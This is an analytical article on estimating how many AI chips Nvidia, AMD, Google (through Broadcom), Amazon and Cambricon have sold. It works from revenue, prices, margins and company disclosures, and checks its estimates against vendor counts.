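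**Networking inside racks.** An NVL72 rack needs a lot of equipment to connect its 72 GPUs, and Nvidia books this equipment as networking revenue. Dividing the rack's price by 72 therefore overstates compute revenue per chip. Networking was 18% of Data Center revenue in the quarter that Epoch AI uses for comparison. This is a rough upper limit on networking's share of a rack's price, since Nvidia also sells networking equipment for use outside racks. Taking 18% off SemiAnalysis's $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU leaves $36,000 to $40,000.

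The model sets sales of the L40, a cheaper data-centre GPU released in 2023, to zero because there is so little information about them. L40 revenue stays in the total, however, so the model converts it into H100s. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. At that year's middle price for an H100, $2.5 billion in L40 sales would inflate the H100 estimate by about 81,000 chips.

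The price per GPU already includes the Grace CPUs inside an NVL72, but not the CPUs that Nvidia sells separately, which are becoming a big business. On Nvidia's August call, Colette Kress reported that Grace had brought in more than $5 billion over the year to July 2026. Even if all of that came from separate CPUs, it would be about 2% of compute revenue. On Nvidia's May call, however, Kress had forecast nearly $20 billion of CPU revenue "this year", and Huang specified on the same call that this meant standalone units. Spread evenly over four quarters, that is $5 billion a quarter, or around 6% of estimated compute revenue for the October 2026 quarter. A deduction of 1 to 5% for everything other than hardware is too small to cover these CPUs as well. Nvidia expects CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028, so the model will need a separate line for CPUs.

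Estimates of chip numbers based on Nvidia's revenue may eventually need to adjust for rental income too, because it doesn't come from additional chips. Nvidia has begun guaranteeing some cloud companies a minimum income from their data centres in return for a share of what they earn above it. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, expects this to bring in billions of dollars over the medium to long term.

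**Fiscal quarters.** Nvidia's quarters end about a month after calendar quarters, so Epoch AI redistributes chips between them by interpolation. In its simplest form, this means that the second calendar quarter of 2026 gets a third of the fiscal quarter that ended in April and two-thirds of the one that ended in July:

⅓ × $60.4 billion + ⅔ × $71.5 billion = $67.8 billion

Using the July quarter unadjusted would overstate compute revenue for April to June by about 5%. The quarter that ends in January 2027 also contains an extra week. Nvidia forecasts total revenue of about $130 billion for that quarter, up 12% from $115.8 billion, but revenue per week would rise by only about 4%.

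### A worked example

The quarter that ended in April 2026 is convenient to work through because it is the last for which Nvidia published compute revenue, $60.4 billion, and because the product mix was unusually simple. Blackwell made up most shipments, Rubin hadn't started shipping, and Nvidia had no revenue from the H200s that the US government had licensed for China. Kress described demand for B300 racks as particularly strong. Large cloud companies had been deploying those racks since mid-2025, spending tens of billions of dollars a quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia no longer reports gaming GPU sales as a separate segment*. Treating every chip as a B300 is therefore a reasonable simplification.

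Suppose that 97% of the revenue was hardware:

$60.4 billion × 0.97 = $58.6 billion

$58.6 billion ÷ $49,000 = 1.20 million chips

$58.6 billion ÷ $38,000 = 1.54 million chips

The middle price gives 1.36 million. At the B300's rated speed, that is about 3.4 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips with a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation draws a hardware share, a product mix and a set of prices at random from their ranges, calculates the chip count, and repeats this many times. The middle 90% of the results form the 90% interval. This avoids the exaggerated range that comes from calculating only a high and a low answer, with every input at its extreme at once.

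The method can also make a total look more certain than it is. Suppose the price estimate for each quarter could be off by 13%. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the total for four equal quarters would be off by about 6.5%. But a forecaster who has misjudged the price of a B300 in one quarter has probably misjudged it the same way in the next three, so the total could easily be off by the full 13%.

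The result responds to different mistakes as follows:

| Change to the central case | Chips |
|---|---:|
| None | 1.36 million |
| True price 10% higher | 1.23 million |
| True price 10% lower | 1.51 million |
| A quarter of revenue came from B200s | 1.41 million |
| All revenue came from B200s | 1.57 million |
| $5 billion of revenue came from separate CPUs | 1.24 million |

Confusing one Blackwell chip with another has little effect on the estimated number of chips, because their prices are close. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* gives compute revenue of $43.0 billion for the October 2025 quarter. If all the hardware had been Blackwell, a B300 share of two-thirds would give 1.02 million chips, and a share of one-half would give 1.04 million.

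Mistakes about cheap chips distort the chip count more. Dividing the $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the April 2025 quarter by the H20's price gives about 400,000 chips, but dividing by the H100's price gives only about 180,000. Because the H20 is cheap, its 13% of 2024 revenue corresponds to about a quarter of the units.

Forecasters now have to estimate compute revenue, the first number in the calculation. The figure of $86.5 billion for October 2026 assumes that networking kept its July share of Data Center revenue. If that share had fallen back to the 16% of a year earlier, compute revenue would be $90.4 billion, and if it had risen to 24%, compute revenue would be $81.8 billion. The error in either case is around 5%, which is smaller than the uncertainty about price, but it would grow if networking kept gaining share.

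The customer groups that Nvidia now reports do not fill the gap, though they might help slightly with prices. SemiAnalysis found that smaller cloud companies paid up to 9% more for a rack than hyperscalers. Libnanews' *Nvidia* calculates that the group that includes those companies grew from about 31% to 44% of Data Center revenue in the year to October 2026. If everyone in the group paid 9% more, this shift would have raised the average price by just over 1%.

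The October quarter also included nearly $20 billion of revenue from the Rubin platform, for which the model has no price range. Two of Kress's remarks on Nvidia's August call suggest an upper limit on the price. She estimated Nvidia's potential revenue at $40 billion per gigawatt of Rubin systems, up from $25 billion for Blackwell, and expected a 4.25-gigawatt site in Ohio to hold about 1.5 million GPUs. Together, these figures imply about $113,000 of revenue per GPU. That includes CPUs, several kinds of networking and another type of accelerator, so revenue from the GPU itself must be much lower. Dividing $20 billion by $113,000 gives about 177,000 Rubin GPUs, while dividing it by the B300's price gives over 460,000. The real number is probably somewhere in this wide range.

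### Checking the model against Nvidia's count

Forecasters can rarely compare an estimate of chip sales with the seller's own total, but on 28 October 2025 Huang gave total shipments for two whole generations of chips at a conference in Washington. The fiscal quarter that Nvidia (2025) reported the following month had ended two days earlier, so his totals and the revenue data cover almost the same period.

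Huang's figures were 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs, both excluding China. But according to small print on his slide, each Blackwell chip had two GPUs. He was counting dies, so the 6 million Blackwell GPUs were 3 million packages, the unit that Epoch AI and most other forecasters use.

| Generation | Huang's count, in packages | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
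| Hopper | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both | 7.0 million | 6.84 million | −2% |

The combined chip count is very close, but partly because the two errors offset each other. They offset less in computing power, where the model's total is 7% too low if each Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100s.

**Hopper.** The Hopper result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI raised its price ranges for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's disclosure. Multiplying compute revenue by Hopper's estimated share gives $126 billion of Hopper sales, compared with Huang's $100 billion. At his implied price of $25,000, that would be 5 million chips, a million more than he disclosed. The model gets close to 4 million only by assuming an average price nearer $30,000.

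Rounding could explain some of the $26 billion difference, as could revenue from servers if Huang counted only the value of the GPUs. Epoch AI also considers L40 sales and software, but both seem too small to explain most of it. L40 sales would have to approach $20 billion to close most of the gap, and doubling the model's allowance for software would remove only about $3 billion. The model may also assign too much revenue to Hopper and too little to the A100 or Blackwell, although Nvidia's remarks about the split were fairly specific.

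Moving revenue from Hopper to Blackwell would reduce both errors, but it can't account for the whole Blackwell gap. The model's estimate consists of about 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s, with an average price of roughly $39,400 if each chip sells at its middle value. At that price, 3 million packages would have cost $118 billion. Nvidia had $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the quarter ending in January 2025 and $111 billion of compute revenue of all kinds over the next nine months. Subtracting the $4.6 billion of H20 sales leaves about $117 billion. That would be slightly too little even if Nvidia had sold no software, H100s or H200s after January 2025, and in fact it sold Hopper chips throughout the year.

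Rounding doesn't explain much of the gap either. The model's 2.54 million packages contain about 5.1 million dies, which would round to 5 million rather than 6 million. Epoch AI also points out that the chief executive of a public company would be more likely to round down than up.

The model's Blackwell chips were worth about $100 billion, or $33,400 each for 3 million chips. This price is near the bottom of the model's B200 range and below its B300 range, but it is consistent with HSBC's estimates and Huang's "30, 40 thousand dollars". SemiAnalysis's higher rack prices may include more networking and other equipment than the model allows for.

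A larger share of cheaper chips would have a similar effect. The model prices every Blackwell as if it came in a rack, but B200s and B100s sold outside racks cost less. Nvidia said that hyperscalers were installing almost 1,000 NVL72 racks a week by April 2025. At $2 million to $3 million of revenue per rack, that comes to $26 billion to $39 billion a quarter, compared with Data Center revenue of $41 billion in the following quarter. Racks therefore accounted for most Blackwell sales, but perhaps not all.

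Epoch AI judged the results close enough and did not try to resolve the difference, but it affects later estimates. If the model still overestimates Blackwell prices by as much as the October 2025 count implies, Nvidia sold about 1.6 million chips in the April 2026 quarter instead of 1.36 million. The higher figure is above the range calculated earlier.

### Dies, packages and rack names

Huang's figure of 6 million followed a change in how Nvidia counted GPUs. At its annual developer conference in March 2025, the company started counting each die in a package as a GPU. *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) described this as the latest rule of "Jensen math". Nvidia had named its Blackwell rack NVL72 because the rack had 72 packages. The Rubin rack would also have 72 packages, but Nvidia called it NVL144 because it counted the two processor dies in each package separately.

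Doubling is not always the right correction. Nvidia planned to put four processor dies in each package of Rubin Ultra, a later product, and to call the corresponding rack NVL576, although it would hold 144 packages.

Nvidia did not apply the new rule consistently. At the October 2025 event, Huang showed a circuit board with two Rubin GPUs and one of Nvidia's new Vera CPUs. Sun (2025) reported in *Nvidia First Presents Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip* that each of these GPUs had two dies. Nvidia was therefore using "GPU" to mean a package when describing the board, but a die when naming the rack that the board went into.

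News reports repeated the figures from the event without converting them from dies to packages. Sun compared 6 million Blackwell GPUs shipped, and an expected 20 million, with 4 million Hoppers over that generation's whole life. A Hopper package has one processor die, so its total is the same whether dies or packages are counted. A Blackwell package has two, so the expected total was 10 million packages, which is 2.5 times Hopper's total instead of five times. Similarly, dividing the $500 billion sales forecast that Huang gave at the same event by the number of dies would give half the actual revenue per package.

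By the second half of 2026, Nvidia had gone back to naming racks by their number of packages. Huang referred to "NVLink-72" racks on the August call, and Nvidia announced in its November results that the "Vera Rubin NVL72", which it had previously called NVL144, had shipped.

The change of name suggests that recent unit counts also refer to packages, but Nvidia often doesn't specify. On the May call, Kress announced that Amazon's cloud business would add more than 1 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, starting in 2026. She did not define the unit then, or in August when she announced the 2 million additional GPUs. If she meant dies, those 2 million would be 1 million packages.

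Other remarks from the same calls suggest that Nvidia was counting packages rather than dies. In May, Huang told investors that the company would sell millions of Rubins and that "every two of them" would be connected to a Vera CPU. Two packages, containing four dies in total, share each Vera, so he would have said "four" if he had been counting dies.

The Ohio site's power capacity suggests that the 1.5 million GPUs are packages rather than dies. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Rubin package would draw about 1,800 watts. At that rate, 1.5 million packages would use 2.7 of the site's 4.25 gigawatts and leave the rest for CPUs, networking and cooling. If the GPUs are dies, there would be only 750,000 packages drawing 1.35 gigawatts, and it would be hard to explain what the other two-thirds of the power was for.

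The Amazon figures are therefore probably packages too, but it is less clear whether they can be added together. Kress called the 2 million GPUs an expansion of the partnership, but did not say how many of the million announced in May Amazon had already received, or whether the 2 million includes the rest. Forecasters could reasonably count anything from 2 million to a little over 3 million.

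## Chips whose sales are hidden inside other numbers: AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese vendors

About a third of the world's AI computing power comes from chips that Nvidia did not design. Cambricon, a small Chinese designer, reports its total unit sales, and Amazon has disclosed a count for one generation of its chips. In most other cases, a forecaster has to start with a larger published figure that includes AI chips, such as a segment's revenue or a supplier's sales, and estimate how much of it comes from those chips. This adds a source of error on top of the uncertainty in the chips' price.

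### AMD

AMD reports revenue from its Instinct AI chips as part of its data center segment, which also includes EPYC server processors, and it does not regularly split the two. Epoch AI therefore first estimates how much of the segment's revenue comes from Instinct, then divides that amount by price, as it does for Nvidia.

The estimate for 2024 depends on two remarks. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told investors that revenue from the MI300, that year's main Instinct series, had exceeded $1 billion in a quarter for the first time between April and June. AMD also disclosed that Instinct revenue for the whole year was more than $5 billion. Epoch AI filled in the rest:

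| Quarter | Data center revenue | Instinct revenue (estimate) | Main evidence |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Q1 2024 | $2.34bn | $0.7bn | Assumed growth path |
| Q2 2024 | $2.83bn | over $1bn | Su's remark |
| Q3 2024 | $3.55bn | $1.5bn | Interpolation |
| Q4 2024 | $3.86bn | $1.8bn | Interpolation |
| Q1 2025 | $3.67bn | $1.3–1.7bn | Weak demand for a new chip |
| Q2 2025 | $3.24bn | $0.8–1.3bn | Export rules, continued weak demand |
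| Q3 2025 | $4.34bn | $1.7–2.4bn | Launch of the MI350 series |

The model uses a price of $10,000 to $15,000 for the MI300X, the main product of 2024. Microsoft reportedly paid about $10,000. At those prices, $5 billion would buy between 330,000 and 500,000 chips. Some of the money was spent on the MI300A, a cheaper version that AMD designed mainly for scientific computing. El Capitan, a US government supercomputer, took 44,500 of them, and Epoch AI estimated from the machine's cost that they were priced at $6,000 to $7,500 each. Those chips account for only about $300 million of revenue, but they could be a tenth of the year's chips, and they don't add to the computing power available to AI companies.

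Epoch AI had less information for 2025. For the second quarter, it estimates AMD's AI chip revenue at $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. Combined with the MI300X price range, this implies between 53,000 and 130,000 chips.

AMD did publish one useful figure in its results for the last quarter of 2025: about $390 million of revenue from MI308 sales in China. AMD had written off much of its stock of this chip after the April 2025 export rules, and it reversed about $360 million of that charge when sales resumed. It reported the details so that investors could see what its profit margin would have been otherwise. If the MI308 sold for as much as the MI300X, the revenue corresponds to 26,000 to 39,000 chips. Epoch AI's documentation treats MI308 exports as having ended in April 2025, so a forecaster who followed it would miss these chips.

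AMD's 2026 results don't give a sales figure for Instinct as a whole. AMD (2026) reported that data center revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter, and Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, put the third quarter at $8.5 billion. Su also told analysts that server sales to both cloud companies and other businesses had more than doubled, which is enough to set an upper limit on Instinct sales.

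If Instinct brought in $1.7 billion to $2.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, the rest of the segment brought in $1.9 billion to $2.6 billion. Doubling the rest gives $3.9 billion to $5.3 billion, and subtracting that from $8.5 billion leaves at most $3.2 billion to $4.6 billion for Instinct, depending on which end of the 2025 estimate is right. Since the segment as a whole grew by slightly less than a factor of two, Instinct must have grown more slowly than AMD's server processors.

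That revenue is harder to convert into chips because AMD began volume shipments of the MI455X during the quarter, and Epoch AI's price list stops at the previous generation. At the $25,000 to $30,000 Epoch assumes for the older MI355X, the upper limit would be between 110,000 and 180,000 chips. The MI455X probably costs more, which would make the true number lower.

### How much Google pays Broadcom

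Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys, but it has bought them mostly from Broadcom, which reports its "AI semiconductor" revenue every quarter. The figure includes networking chips. On earnings calls, Broadcom's executives have put the share from custom accelerators, which they call XPUs, at roughly 65 to 70%. In fiscal 2024, which ended around the start of November that year, the calculation was:

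$12.2 billion × 65–70% = $7.9–8.5 billion of XPU revenue

$7.9–8.5 billion − $1.0 billion from Meta = about $7–7.5 billion from Google

Meta was Broadcom's other main XPU customer. It spent about $987 million with Broadcom, a figure that became public only because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. Some of that money may have paid for products other than XPUs, in which case Google's share of XPU revenue was a little higher.

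Broadcom's AI revenue in fiscal 2025 was almost exactly $20 billion. AllMind's *AVGO Q3 2025 Earnings Call* quotes Tan as saying that XPUs made up 65% of AI revenue in the quarter that ended in August. If that share held all year, XPU revenue was about $13 billion. Epoch AI estimates Google's part of this in two ways. The first assumes that Google accounted for about 90% of XPU revenue, which gives roughly $12 billion. The second assumes that Google's TPU spending grew by about 75%, in line with its total capital spending, which gives $12 billion to $13 billion.

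The two results agree, but the upper end of the second can't be right. If Google had spent $13 billion, that would have left nothing for other customers, yet Tan described growing demand from Google and two other XPU customers on the same call. Analysts' models put Google's spending at $11 billion to $13 billion, and the lower half of that range seems more likely.

### Pricing a TPU from its parts

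TPUs have no list price because Google was until recently the only buyer. Epoch AI instead estimates what each version costs Broadcom to produce and adds Broadcom's profit. It estimates the cost of the processor die from the reported price of a silicon wafer, the size of the die and the share of dies that work. For memory, it multiplies the capacity by a reported price per gigabyte. It estimates the cost of packaging from TSMC's packaging revenue and capacity. The production cost also includes the circuit board, power delivery, assembly and testing.

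The price then follows from the gross margin, which is the share of the price that remains after production costs:

price = cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Epoch AI uses a margin of 50 to 65% for Broadcom, centred on about 60%. At 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.

| TPU version | Production cost | Price to Google | Middle price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 |
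| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 |

Because the prices differ so much, the forecaster also needs to know which versions Google was buying. Fiscal 2024's $7.25 billion would have bought 2.7 million chips if Google had spent it all on the v5e, but only 1.2 million if it had spent it all on the v5p. Google publishes little about the mix, so Epoch AI relies on product announcements and conversations with people who follow TPUs. Those people said production switches quickly from one version to the next within each of two lines, one for cheaper chips and one for the larger chips used in training. Nvidia's generations, by contrast, overlap for much longer.

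Broadcom's margin on these chips is also uncertain. Tan suggested in early 2024 that custom chips could earn about the same gross margin as the whole company, then around 75%. During 2025, Broadcom told investors that XPUs had lower margins than the rest of the business, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. In early 2026, when someone suggested 45 to 50%, Tan firmly disagreed and compared the AI business with Broadcom's other chips. If a v7 costs $5,000 to make, its price would be $10,000 at a 50% margin, $12,500 at 60% and $20,000 at 75%.

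Other analysts' prices for the older TPUs are close to Epoch AI's, but they disagree about the v7. One semiconductor research firm put it at $8,000, another analyst at $13,000, and the news site The Information reported $12,000. Suppose that Google and others spent $10 billion on v7s:

| Price of a v7 | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---:|---:|
| $8,000 | 1.25 million | 2.9 million |
| $12,000 | 0.83 million | 1.9 million |
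| $13,000 | 0.77 million | 1.8 million |

The cost model gives some reason to doubt the lowest price. If a v7 costs about $5,000 to make, selling it for $8,000 would leave a margin of 37.5%, well below the 45 to 50% that Tan rejected as too low. The research firm could still be right if the chip costs less to make than Epoch AI thinks. To earn a 60% margin at $8,000, it would have to cost $3,200 to make.

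Published margins need checking too. In Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of Broadcom's call for the quarter that ended on 2 August 2026, finance chief Amie Thuener gives the chip segment's gross margin as approximately 76%. But she also gives operating expenses of 6% of revenue and an operating margin of 61%, which imply a gross margin of 67%. Since 67% also fits Broadcom's overall margin, 76% is almost certainly a slip or a transcription error. Applying 76% to the v7 would give a price of about $21,000 and a chip count roughly 40% too low.

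### What changed at Broadcom and Google in 2026

The 65 to 70% rule stopped working in 2026. Broadcom (2026) reported $10.8 billion of AI revenue for the quarter that ended on 3 May. According to MarketBeat, networking made up nearly 40% of that, and Tan expected its share to settle closer to 30%. In the next quarter, XPUs made up 73% of the $16.7 billion of AI revenue, so networking's share had already fallen to at most 27%.

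May quarter: $10.8 billion × about 60% = $6.5 billion

August quarter: $16.7 billion × 73% = $12.2 billion

XPU revenue therefore grew by nearly 90% in three months, and revenue in the August quarter alone was almost as high as in all of fiscal 2025. A forecaster who applied 65% to both quarters would have overestimated XPU revenue by about 8% in the first and underestimated it by about 11% in the second, and would have put growth at only 54%.

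On the August-quarter call, Tan also said that XPU "shipments" had risen more than 3.5 times in a year. He was probably referring to revenue rather than the number of chips. The reported growth rates imply XPU revenue of about $3.4 billion a year earlier, so revenue had grown 3.6 times. If the number of chips had grown by the same factor, the average price would have stayed about the same, even though Broadcom had moved from TPUs priced between $4,000 and $6,000 to the v7, priced at around $12,000.

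Subtracting other customers has become much harder. Broadcom had six XPU customers by August 2026. During the quarter it delivered v7s in high volume to Anthropic as well as Google, and shipped Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom accelerator. In 2024, subtracting Meta's $987 million changed Google's total only slightly, but no one outside these companies knows how the $12.2 billion is divided among them.

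Anthropic's v7s count toward an estimate of how many TPUs exist, but not toward an estimate of what Google owns. Their price may also be different. In 2025, Tan told investors that a new customer had ordered more than $10 billion of racks based on XPUs (the transcript has "AI regs"). As with Nvidia's racks, dividing that sum by the price of a bare chip would overestimate the number of chips.

Chips for Meta and OpenAI must be subtracted from the TPU estimate, and Epoch AI does not count them anywhere else. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, though most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Epoch AI judged that all the chips it leaves out, including Microsoft's Maia and those of several start-ups, made up less than 10% of global AI computing power. That estimate may not hold, because it predates Jalapeño's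 first shipments and the newest MTIA chips.

Broadcom's revenue is becoming a less complete measure of TPU sales. The Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek is working with Google on one version of the next generation, the v8t, while Broadcom has started shipping another, the v8i. Chips that Google buys through MediaTek won't appear in Broadcom's accounts. The v8i also has more memory than the v7, so it needs its own cost estimate. Broadcom attributes part of the fall in its overall gross margin, which it expected to drop from 78% to 73% over the year to its October quarter, to the growing memory content of XPUs.

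Google now sells TPUs to outside customers, but this has not yet solved the price problem. The Standard's *Google's Nvidia chip challenge boosts cloud sales, crimps cash flow*, a Reuters story from October 2026, reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, called the contribution from TPU sales "meaningful" but published neither revenue nor margins. In *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026), Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, explained that customers buy a complete system with networking, storage and software. Even if Alphabet published TPU revenue, analysts would have to subtract an unknown amount for these other components before dividing by the price of a chip.

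Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion in the quarter, an increase of about $15.6 billion. TPU sales almost certainly did not exceed that increase, but this upper bound is far too loose to be useful because it also includes growth in everything else Google Cloud sells.

An estimate can also count the same chip twice, because a TPU that Google buys from Broadcom and resells adds to both companies' revenue. It is safer to count the chip once, at Broadcom, and use Google's figures only to work out who has it. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told analysts that the company's inventory now includes unsold TPU systems. Broadcom's revenue already includes those chips, although nobody is using them yet.

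### Amazon and the Trainium2 estimate

Amazon has its AI chips made for its own data centres and rents them to customers, so for most of their history there have been no chip sales to observe. Its spending is also hard to estimate from a supplier's revenue, as Google's can be from Broadcom's, because Amazon owns a chip designer, Annapurna Labs, and does more of the design itself than Google does. Its outside design partners, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom earns from the TPU. SemiAnalysis estimates that each Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000.

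In early January 2026, You and colleagues instead estimated the number of Trainium2 chips from data centres. They used satellite images and company statements for two large sites that Amazon built for Anthropic, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and near Canton, Mississippi. They credited New Carlisle with 1 million chips, a number Amazon had promised by the end of 2025, and Canton with about 300,000. They judged that these two sites held about half of all Trainium2 chips, which gave a total of 2 to 3 million, with a best estimate of 2.5 million.

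On 5 February 2026, Amazon said that Trainium2 was "fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed". The earlier estimate was about 1.8 times that number.

Two errors multiplied to produce this. The smaller was the count at the two sites. Epoch AI later estimated that about 714,000 chips were online at New Carlisle in late December and 320,000 in Mississippi, or just over a million altogether instead of 1.3 million. The original count had included chips that were due to come online within days, on the reasoning that Amazon must already have bought them. The larger error was the sites' share of the total. A million out of 1.4 million is 74%, not 50%:

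(1.3 ÷ 1.03) × (74% ÷ 52%) = 1.26 × 1.42 = 1.8

Some of the evidence available in January pointed towards the higher share. Amazon had reported that Trainium2 rental revenue grew 150% in the third quarter of 2025, as the new sites were opening. If the sites caused all of that growth, they already provided 60% of the revenue, and New Carlisle kept expanding afterwards. You et al. inferred from this that the sites held more than half of the chips in Amazon's cloud. They settled on a lower share of the total partly because Anthropic had used other Trainium chips before the sites opened, and because the research firm Omdia had estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million custom AI chips of all kinds in 2024.

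They also had a forecast from Morgan Stanley that turned out to be very accurate. In February 2025, the bank used TSMC's packaging capacity to predict that 1.1 million Trainium2 chips would be produced that year. Adding the roughly 300,000 that Epoch AI now assigns to 2024 gives 1.4 million. In January, You and colleagues had thought the bank's forecasts were too low, because the two data centres alone seemed to contain that many chips.

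Epoch AI later redid the data-centre calculation with better inputs. It assumed that the two sites held 70 to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips, and that Anthropic used 60 to 90% of all Trainium2 chips. This gave a total of 1.9 million chips, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure is near the bottom of that interval. Counting chips at known sites gives a good minimum, but estimating the total also requires knowing how many chips are elsewhere, which satellite images of the known sites don't show.

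The correction affected Amazon's total more than the world total. About 1.5 Trainium2 chips equal one H100, so removing 1.1 million of them cuts the world total by around 730,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 5% of the 15 million that Epoch AI had announced in January.

### What "landed" means

The 1.4 million figure is the best available evidence on Trainium, but "landed" has no standard meaning and could refer to chips that Amazon has received or to chips that are running. Converge Digest, a trade publication, rewrote the phrase as "1.4 million chips deployed" without evidence for that reading. Epoch AI leans towards chips in operation, because "fully subscribed" means that customers have reserved all the capacity. In that case, the number delivered would be somewhat higher.

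The date is also uncertain, because Amazon listed the figure among its recent highlights, outside the section on quarterly results. It probably describes early February rather than the end of December. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received about 650,000 chips in the second half of 2025, or 108,000 a month. If chips take one to three months to install, the number delivered would be 100,000 to 300,000 higher than the number running. Moving the date back five weeks, to the end of December, would lower the figure by about 130,000. These adjustments work in opposite directions, and Epoch AI kept 1.4 million as its estimate for the end of 2025, with an error of perhaps 10%. The number is also slightly rounded down, since Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%* quotes chief executive Andy Jassy as saying "over 1.4 million".

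The split of the total over time is less reliable. Epoch AI assigns about 300,000 chips to 2024 and 450,000 to the first half of 2025, mainly from a SemiAnalysis chart of relative growth. That makes 750,000 by the middle of 2025, the same number Epoch AI believes were at New Carlisle and Canton alone by then. Anthropic had Trainium capacity elsewhere, and Amazon used some itself, so either Amazon received more of the chips early on or the count at the two sites is too high.

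### Amazon's later disclosures

Amazon has published no comparable number for Trainium3, the next generation. Jassy expected customers to commit to nearly all of its supply by the middle of 2026, but the size of that supply is unknown. Epoch AI left the chip out of its February estimates. That probably made little difference to the 2025 figures, because Amazon said in an April letter to shareholders that Trainium3 first shipped at the start of 2026. Leaving it out of estimates for 2026 would be a serious omission.

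The number of older Amazon chips is also uncertain, but it affects the total less. Estimates for the first Trainium and a related chip, Inferentia, range from 200,000 to 1 million for 2024. Each chip has around 30% of a Trainium2's rated speed, so even a million of them would provide less than a fifth of the computing power of Amazon's custom chips.

Amazon discloses more about revenue, which it gives as an annual run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. In February, the run rate was more than $10 billion for Trainium and Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported over $20 billion for Amazon's custom chips, which also include Nitro, the chip that handles security and management inside its servers. *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026) reported that the figure had passed $25 billion by the end of July. The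 wider definition probably explains much of the apparent doubling between February and April. The run rate then grew by about a quarter in just under four months.

Even a clean series of revenue figures would be hard to convert into a number of chips. The revenue comes from customers renting computers that contain Amazon's chips, and Amazon collects rent on each chip for years after installing it, so dividing the revenue by a production cost of $4,000 per chip would give a meaningless answer.

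On Amazon's October call, Jassy told analysts that the company was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. That is about 6,200 a day, or 570,000 a quarter. The figure includes the Nvidia chips that Amazon buys in large numbers, so it is an upper limit on Trainium installations at that pace. Epoch AI estimates Trainium2 deliveries at around 325,000 a quarter in late 2025.

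Amazon may eventually sell Trainium as a product. Jassy first raised the possibility in July, and by October the company planned to make the chips more widely available in late 2027, according to Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out*. Forecasters could then use chip sales in their estimates, though Amazon might report them only as part of its cloud revenue, as Google does.

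### Cambricon: starting from a unit count

According to its annual report, Cambricon sold 117,436 units in 2025 and produced 127,673. But these totals combine its data-centre AI chip, the Siyuan 590, with what Cambricon calls edge products, which are small, cheap chips for devices such as cameras and machines. Epoch AI separates the two as follows.

The report gives growth from 2024 of 409.84% in production and 201.57% in unit sales, so Cambricon made about 25,042 units in 2024 and sold about 38,943. Independent estimates put sales of the Siyuan 590 that year at 25,000 to 26,000, so Epoch AI treats all 25,042 units produced as Siyuan 590s and the remaining 13,901 units sold as edge chips. Edge revenue was 6.54 million yuan, or about 471 yuan ($65) per chip.

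In 2025, edge revenue fell to 3.39 million yuan. At the same price per chip:

3,393,000 ÷ 471 = about 7,200 edge chips

117,436 − 7,200 = about 110,200 Siyuan 590s

Cambricon's data-centre revenue was 6.48 billion yuan, which gives an implied price of about 58,800 yuan, or $8,500, for each Siyuan 590.

The 2024 step makes the questionable assumption that Cambricon produced no edge chips that year and sold every Siyuan 590 it made, but the 2025 estimate hardly depends on it. If edge chips made up 20,000 of the units sold in 2024, rather than 13,901, the estimated price of an edge chip would fall to 327 yuan and the 2025 estimate for the Siyuan 590 would fall 3%, to about 107,000. Whatever the split between the two kinds of chip, Cambricon can't have sold more than 117,436 Siyuan 590s in 2025.

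Other evidence also supports the 2024 figure of 25,042 chips. Cambricon's largest customer, widely believed to be TikTok's owner ByteDance, provided 79.1% of its revenue that year. According to separate reports, ByteDance bought about 20,000 chips, which is 80% of that figure.

The implied price is less reliable than the count because data-centre revenue includes complete servers. The price rose 26% from 46,560 yuan in 2024, when one dominant customer could bargain for a discount and Nvidia's H20 was still available in China. Press reports from September 2025 gave a market price of 60,000 to 80,000 yuan, so the average for the year is plausible if the biggest buyers paid less. For its quarterly estimates, Epoch AI divides the year's chips in proportion to revenue, which assigns too many to the later quarters if Cambricon was charging more by then.

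At about 0.26 H100-equivalents per chip (a rating open to dispute), the whole year's sales come to only 29,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's B300 sales in the third quarter of 2025 were nearly 50 times that, so the best-documented unit count in the industry has almost no effect on the world total.

### Huawei: choosing between other people's estimates

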